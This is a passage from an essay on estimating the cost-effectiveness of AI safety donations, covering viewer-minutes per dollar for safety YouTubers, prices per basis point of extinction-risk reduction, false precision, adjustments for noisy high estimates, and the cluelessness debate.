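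Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That still gives an expected reduction of 8%, so the possibility of harm changes the answer much only if harm is nearly as likely as benefit, or larger when it happens. Dickens did not think adjusting an input was enough, and held that people entering the field should first be able to explain why past work was harmful and how theirs will differ.

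### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Public estimates for actual AI safety organisations are rarer than estimates for hypothetical careers. In May 2025, Lydia Nottingham tried to evaluate donations to AI safety nonprofits and described the attempt in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*. In about 20 hours of work, Nottingham distinguished groups that check whether AI is safe from groups that try to make it safer, and listed 13 of the second kind. Six of the 13 were publicly seeking donations, but Nottingham was unsure how to rank them and gave no figures.

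That September, the video maker Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates such as how far a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. Dickens answered that nothing close to GiveWell's rigour was possible, and knew of only one rougher attempt, Sempere's from 2021. A week later, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published a first attempt for the part of the field that was easiest to measure. They worked with Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, and scored each channel by its quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

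quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*f × *Q*m

*Q*ₐ is the importance of the audience, set at 1 for a random person and as high as a billion for the US president alone. *Q*f measures how well a video conveys an important message relative to the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. *Q*m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the evaluator's own values. Good channels scored about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and advertisements would buy about 8.

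Trazzi replied that the score for his TikTok clips should be 389 instead of 18, because the estimate had understated the viewing time by an order of magnitude and used a cost of $24,000 when the grant work had cost $8,000. Abramovitch accepted data corrections in general but argued that unpaid weeks also count and that the right cost was $26,000. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the score comes to about 120, more than six times the original. The quality weights were even less settled, with Trazzi rating the clips ten times as highly as Abramovitch had and an associated YouTube channel more than thirteen times as highly.

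The choice of unit also affected the ranking. Jeff Kaufman preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour, although the second option scores higher (240 million minutes against 200 million). When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch doubted that a clip of under a minute ever led anyone to act, and thought value rose almost in proportion to time watched. Chen was more confident in the relative rankings than in what one quality-adjusted minute was worth. Mox was nevertheless already using a figure of this kind, about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, to justify spending on a planned three-month paid fellowship for twenty creators of AI safety content.

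### What price counts as good

An estimate in basis points helps donors only if they know how much to pay per basis point. One way to set that price is to estimate what the reduction in risk is worth. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would save about 800,000 of the people now alive in expectation, which is worth $4 billion at roughly GiveWell's price of $5,000 per life. Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved implies $20 billion per basis point.

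Sempere argues in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) that such prices can help a donor choose between existential risk and global health, but that a donor choosing among existential risk projects should ask how much the cheapest available basis point of risk reduction costs. Similarly, Sempere once valued a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, but had no reason to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

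Linch Zhang's 2021 estimate, $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, was closer to this second kind of price and was based on gut feeling about the pool of available grants. A donation adviser's scale from March 2026 uses a different unit, a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future for $5 billion. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40%, reducing it by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding one from 60% to 61%, an improvement of 1.7%. At $5 billion per 1% improvement, the price is about $83 million per basis point.

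Using some placeholder inputs, the adviser scored an extra dollar for AI safety nonprofits at 1 on this scale and an extra dollar for one congressional candidate's campaign at 75. The nonprofits' average dollar would have scored about 10, because the adviser assumed that 1% more funding would add only 0.1% to their value. The adviser could not publish many of the conversions behind the real estimates.

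Sempere's review proposes three thresholds for the cost of reducing existential risk. The strictest is the price at which the existential risk community could eliminate all the risk by spending all its money. Sempere assumed $3 billion to $15 billion of funding and a total risk of 7% to 30%, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. Funders should be eager to back anything cheaper. The loosest threshold is based on a hypothetical emergency project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This gives about $3 billion per basis point, and Sempere would reject anything more expensive.

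The threshold is the cost of reducing risk through technical AI safety research, which a donor could always fund instead. Sempere estimated this cost by dividing the community's total spending by the risk it had removed, an estimated 0.01% to 2%.

| Basis for the price | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Spending all available money to remove all the risk | $5.4 million (90% interval $1.5 million to $13.2 million) |
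| Technical AI safety research | median $26.7 million (range $1.8 million to $1.25 billion) |
| The March 2026 unit, with a 40% chance of takeover | $83 million |
| Zhang's judgement of available grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
| The largest conceivable emergency project | about $3 billion (90% interval $400 million to $23 billion) |
| Present lives at $5,000 each | $4 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's value for a world saved | $20 billion |

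In Sempere's model, the mean cost of reducing risk by one basis point through technical research is $94 billion, about 3,500 times the median. The mean is so high because in a few draws the community has removed almost no risk, and dividing by a number near zero produces an enormous cost. Averaging the risk reduction per dollar instead gives 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget should use this second average, because it gives the expected reduction in risk that the money buys.

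The review also makes a conversion error. It cites default settings from a model by Rethink Priorities, a research group, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The printed cost is below Sempere's strictest threshold, while the correct one is 25 to 60 times too high.

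Sempere wrote the review a few years earlier for SoGive, which evaluates grants, and its inputs date from then. Sempere published it in July 2026 to "mark the end of an era". Having lost the "youthful innocence" to think such work worth the effort, given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions, Sempere doubted being able to produce it again.

Some of those institutions do make estimates. In reply to Trazzi, a staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates to look for the best marginal opportunities. Open Philanthropy had at least one estimate, its figure for a world saved. Chen thought neither had much incentive to publish its analyses, since both would get funded anyway and publication would expose them to criticism. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that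 estimates in this field go out of date quickly, because a line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. When a reader asked in April 2026 what Manifund had published since, Chen pointed to the YouTube estimates and said nothing else was in preparation.

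## Whether the numbers are falsely precise

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows. Critics of AI safety models use the phrase for four problems: the inputs may be guesses, the distributions may mislead readers, the highest estimates may contain the largest errors, and there may be no justified probability to enter. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, widening the intervals doesn't correct an estimate that is a thousand times too high.

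### Guessed inputs

In reply to Trazzi's 2025 request for estimates, Dickens conceded that the modeller would have to make up some of the numbers, that readers would widely disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the result, as happened when Sempere put different inputs into ALLFED's model. Dickens still thought such estimates were underrated and wanted people to put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

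For example, Dickens linked to a model with "extremely made-up inputs" that compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark that might lead developers to give AI systems more concern for animals. About two hours later, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark had cost roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. A donor who only felt that the benchmark was expensive would have relied on the same wrong guess, but Kaņepājs would have had no figure to correct. A model also shows which guesses matter, as the GovAI estimate did despite its arithmetic errors.

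Some people think the uncertainty is too large for numerical estimates to help. In the comments on *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one person estimated the value of a year's research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Assuming that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that a full solution was "50% of what is necessary for an existential win", the commenter calculated 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms. The commenter called the estimate terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours of work could narrow it considerably. Another person replied that the uncertainty was "irreducibly huge", that a final figure would mislead less well-informed donors, and that the meaning of the 50% was unclear.

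The calculation assumes that solving alignment would remove 50 percentage points of risk. If a solution would instead halve a risk of 20%, it would remove 10 points, and the year's research would be worth about 0.3 microdooms. The sceptic could spot this problem because the commenter had written down the 50%, but a donor who saw only "1.7 microdooms" could not. The sceptic therefore wanted charities to publish their own calculations and assumptions, and doubted that an outside evaluator's totals would be useful. Replying to Trazzi, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly thought that estimates might make sense if they were conditional on a stated worldview, but that any estimate ignoring the fundamental disagreements was "pretty doomed".

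Gregory Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding guesses makes them worse, even if it makes them look more modest. Rounding 12% to 10% lowers it by one-sixth, and four such errors in the same direction would roughly halve the product of four inputs. Forecasting data support this. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing numerical probabilities with coarser categories, similar to those behind phrases like "unlikely", consistently reduced accuracy. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events.

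The researchers could score those forecasts because the outcomes were known. People will also eventually know whether AGI arrived before 2030, but nobody will ever observe how many percentage points GovAI added to the chance that it went well. Rounding a guess about GovAI's influence still loses information, but the guess may not contain much.

Lewis would keep the exact number and also report its resilience, meaning how much it is likely to change. For example, a forecaster might estimate 12% and say they expect that to shift by six points after another five hours of work.

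### What a distribution over a probability means

Lewis's forecaster states what the range covers, which modellers often fail to do. A reader commenting on Sempere's 2022 post about the nine AI safety grants asked what the participants' distributions represented, and said that point estimates of expected value would have been better. Suppose an evaluator thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being misguided and useless. The reader didn't know whether the evaluator should multiply every value in the distribution for useful research by 0.2, or give a wider distribution with most of the probability near zero.

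If useful research is worth 1 to 10 microdooms, with a mean of about 4.0, multiplying by a 0.2 chance that the research is useful gives a range of 0.2 to 2. Sempere suggested a mixture distribution, which keeps the useful and useless cases separate. The mixture has an 80% chance of being exactly zero and a 90% interval from 0 to about 5.1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.81, so a funder who needs only the expected value can use a point estimate.

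Sempere defended distributions because they allow other calculations, including sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs that matter most, and value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much it would help to learn more. Suppose the funder could instead make a grant worth exactly 1 microdoom. That grant has a higher expected value than the research, which is worth 0.81. But if a study could establish whether the research is misguided, there is a 20% chance that it would find the research useful. The funder would then switch to the research, which would be worth 4.0 microdooms on average. The study therefore adds 0.2 × (4.0 − 1), or about 0.6 microdooms, in expectation, and the two point estimates alone are not enough to calculate this.

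The reader proposed a clearer question for future grants. Before the money goes out, evaluators could give a distribution for the point estimate they expect to make afterwards. Sempere conceded that point estimates might have been better for the 2022 experiment, but thought the field should aim for distributions. The extra complexity did leave room for mistakes. For one grant, the post gave a participant's range as 250 to 320, although the participant's median was 35 and all nine grants were supposed to add up to about 100.

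Whether a range turned out to be wrong also depends on what it was meant to cover. In the GovAI model, Sempere gave a 90% interval of 1% to 30% for the probability of AGI before 2030. The Metaculus forecast now implies a little under one half, which falls outside the interval. That makes the interval wrong if it was meant to cover what forecasters would believe four years later, but not if it was meant to cover what Sempere might have concluded after more thought in 2022.

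In a comment under Trazzi's post, Claire Zabel pointed out that estimates about AI safety can go out of date. She contrasted the field with global health, where GiveWell can draw on a study that took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT had then existed for less than three years. A modeller in such a fast-changing field may give a reasonable interval and still have to redo it a year or two later.

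A summary of a correct distribution can still mislead. Suppose a project has a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves one. The mean is 0.048 × 1,000 + 0.952 × 1, or about 49 lives. But the 90% interval runs from 1 to 1, because it leaves out the top 5% of outcomes, which include every case in which the project saves 1,000 lives. If the chance were 5.2%, the mean would rise only to about 53, but the interval would run from 1 to 1,000. Most of the value of AI safety work may also come from a small chance of a very large effect, so a reader needs the mean as well as the interval.

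Those two figures don't show whether projects would tend to succeed or fail together. If a donor funds twenty projects like this one and their results are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one saves 1,000 lives. If a single unknown fact decides all twenty results, such as whether today's safety methods will work on far more capable systems, the chance stays at 4.8%. The expected total is about 979 lives saved in both cases.

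One of Sempere's readers predicted that honest estimates of the value of work on the far future would span at least seven orders of magnitude and include negative values. The reader thought most people would choose among several such distributions simply by comparing their means.

### Adjusting high estimates

Choosing the project with the highest estimate creates a further problem, often called the optimizer's curse. When estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Holden Karnofsky proposed a correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, which he co-founded.

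Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars with one that has three reviews averaging 5. Most people would trust the first rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real reviews. With that formula, the restaurants would score 4.70 and 3.97.

For a charity, the evaluator's prior takes the place of the imaginary reviews. A prior is a distribution for what the evaluator would expect before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the two central values, weighted by the inverse of their variances:

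adjusted value = (prior / *σ*ₚ² + estimate / *σ*ₑ²) / (1 / *σ*ₚ² + 1 / *σ*ₑ²)

Here *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and *σ*ₑ is that of the error. For lognormal quantities, the same formula works with logarithms. On a scale of powers of ten, an ordinary project scores 0 and a project a thousand times as good scores 3. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the ordinary one. If a project's estimate is 3 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate gets one-tenth of the total weight and the prior gets the rest, so the adjusted value is 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, the adjusted estimate is that the project is about twice as good as an ordinary one, instead of 1,000 times as good.

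That factor of 2 is a median. The adjusted mean is about 3.6, compared with 1.9 for a project the funder knows nothing about beyond the prior. If a funder evaluated 100 projects under these assumptions, the highest estimate would typically be around 9,000 times the ordinary value, but that project's actual value would be about 2.5 times the ordinary value.

The correction depends heavily on the prior. The table shows the adjusted median for an original estimate of 1,000, with standard deviations in powers of ten.

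| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 32 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 120 | 32 |

BeerAdvocate could calculate its average rating. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and noted that no average was available for any of these. He preferred to rely on intuition because he thought it drew on far more information than he could write into a formula, but this makes the adjustment hard to check.

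In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that evaluators should adjust their estimates, as part of calculating expected value correctly, but disagreed about the shape of the prior. Some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost, so a lognormal distribution can't describe them all. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior's width matters. Barry assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved was at the boundary of the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, the typical cost is about $4,500 per life, but if they span only one, it is about $260.

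The differences become enormous when the estimate includes the far future. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, began with an unadjusted estimate that work on existential risk was 10⁴⁰ times as valuable as giving cash to poor households, with an error of two orders of magnitude. A lognormal prior reduced the figure to 225 with a standard deviation of 0.5, to 100 million with a standard deviation of 1, and to 250 trillion with a standard deviation of 1.5. Dickens chose 0.5 partly because it gave sensible results for more familiar comparisons, such as bed nets and cash, but admitted that this "begs the question a bit".

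Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that if the prior's shape is fixed by assumption, no evidence can show that the shape is wrong. Evidence that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, for instance, should make very large effects more plausible. Shulman suggested combining several possible distributions and updating their weights. Dickens expected that even a 10% weight on a Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail, would make high estimates much more credible. One of Dickens's Pareto priors gave 9.42 × 10¹⁶. Giving that result a 10% weight and 225 a 90% weight produces an average of about 9 × 10¹⁵.

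Adjustment therefore can't settle how AI safety compares with global health. It is more useful for comparing AI safety projects with one another, because the value of the far future cancels out of their ratios. An evaluator still needs a prior for how much these projects differ, but can leave out the factor of 10⁴⁰.

GiveWell now makes most of its corrections to individual inputs. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, gives the example of a trial in which deworming children raised their adult income. GiveWell cut the measured effect by 87% because nobody had replicated the result and it seemed implausibly large. It rejected a proposal by Noah Haber, a critic of its models, to rank programmes by the 20th percentile of their simulated results, since that would penalise uncertainty twice, once in the inputs and again in the ranking. Haber's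 rule would also value the project with a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives at one life.

Sempere made a similar adjustment to an input by replacing GovAI's five-point effect with a distribution that averaged 2.6. But GiveWell acknowledges that neither sceptical inputs nor Monte Carlo sampling can correct a model with the wrong structure. For example, if a modeller leaves out a way for a project to do harm, it will be missing from every draw.

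### When the sign is unknown

Leaving out a possible harm can make a bad project look good. The commenter who estimated the value of MATS research also considered a campaign for AI regulation. With a 4% chance of success and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk if it succeeds, the campaign is worth 400 microdooms. But the commenter warned that industry might capture the new regulator, which could increase risk by five percentage points instead. The campaign is then worth 280 microdooms if the chance of capture is 5%, and −320 if the chance is 30%.

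A Squiggle user would put a distribution over that chance and calculate one expected value. Some philosophers think this is unjustified when the evidence doesn't favour any particular distribution. They would use imprecise probabilities, a set of probabilities with no weights. If the set runs from 5% to 30%, the campaign's expected value ranges from −320 to 280. Under a common decision rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the set. The campaign is then neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as doing nothing. If the evidence narrowed the set to 5% to 10%, the range would be 160 to 280 and the campaign would be better than doing nothing.

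Philosophers call people clueless when they cannot compare the total consequences of their actions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this applies to AI safety because people can describe the future only in coarse categories and haven't thought of many of the possibilities. The category "misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of the resources. The possibilities people have considered may also be a biased sample, because people tend to notice those that interest them or make their work look useful.

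DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. Control research might reduce the danger, but it might also make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful work. In DiGiovanni's model, it changes the probability that rogue AI permanently takes charge by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the probability of a lasting future under benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1. DiGiovanni says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air" to illustrate that there is no reason to narrow the ranges. In the model, control research is beneficial or harmful depending on which values one picks from these ranges.

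Microdoom models estimate how much a project reduces the chance of a given outcome, but they assume that reducing it makes the world better overall. DiGiovanni doubts even that assumption, because humans and misaligned AIs might each colonise space in many ways, some much worse than others.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other, though other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would remain. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes in the 2025 post, doubt that the imprecision is so severe. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk are expected to save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies in the same post that they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire.

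MacAskill has also argued that unforeseen harms and benefits should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the harms or the benefits are larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and that discovering a new effect should change one's beliefs about effects not yet discovered. When a commenter suggested updating the estimate in the direction of the new evidence, DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't determine an overall change.

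Lewis defends precise probabilities on the practical grounds that people who use them make better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that measuring "better" already requires a precise distribution over the decisions people will face. Friedman and colleagues could avoid that dispute in geopolitics by scoring forecasts against events, but nobody can score estimates of an AI safety grant's total effect on the far future in this way.

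Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises probably the most troublesome objection for DiGiovanni. He points out that people face unawareness in ordinary decisions too, since nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, yet they don't seem clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that the everyday choice stays the same however one reasonably fills in the missing details, while a comparison of effects on the far future does not. But nobody has checked every possibility for sandwiches either. If common sense can justify ignoring unknown sandwich hazards, DiGiovanni needs to explain why it can't also support a rough judgement about AI safety. A poorer understanding of the far future and a history of discoveries that reversed earlier conclusions are good reasons for less confidence, but it is harder to show that they rule out any judgement at all.

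Cluelessness casts doubt on the practice of reporting a single mean when its sign depends on an input nobody can estimate reliably. For the regulation campaign, a modeller could also report the break-even chance of capture, which is one in six. Above that, the campaign does harm on average. Cluelessness gives donors no reason to replace a model with intuition, because an intuitive judgement about total consequences has the same gaps. It also doesn't favour bed nets over AI safety if donors count the far-future effects of both.
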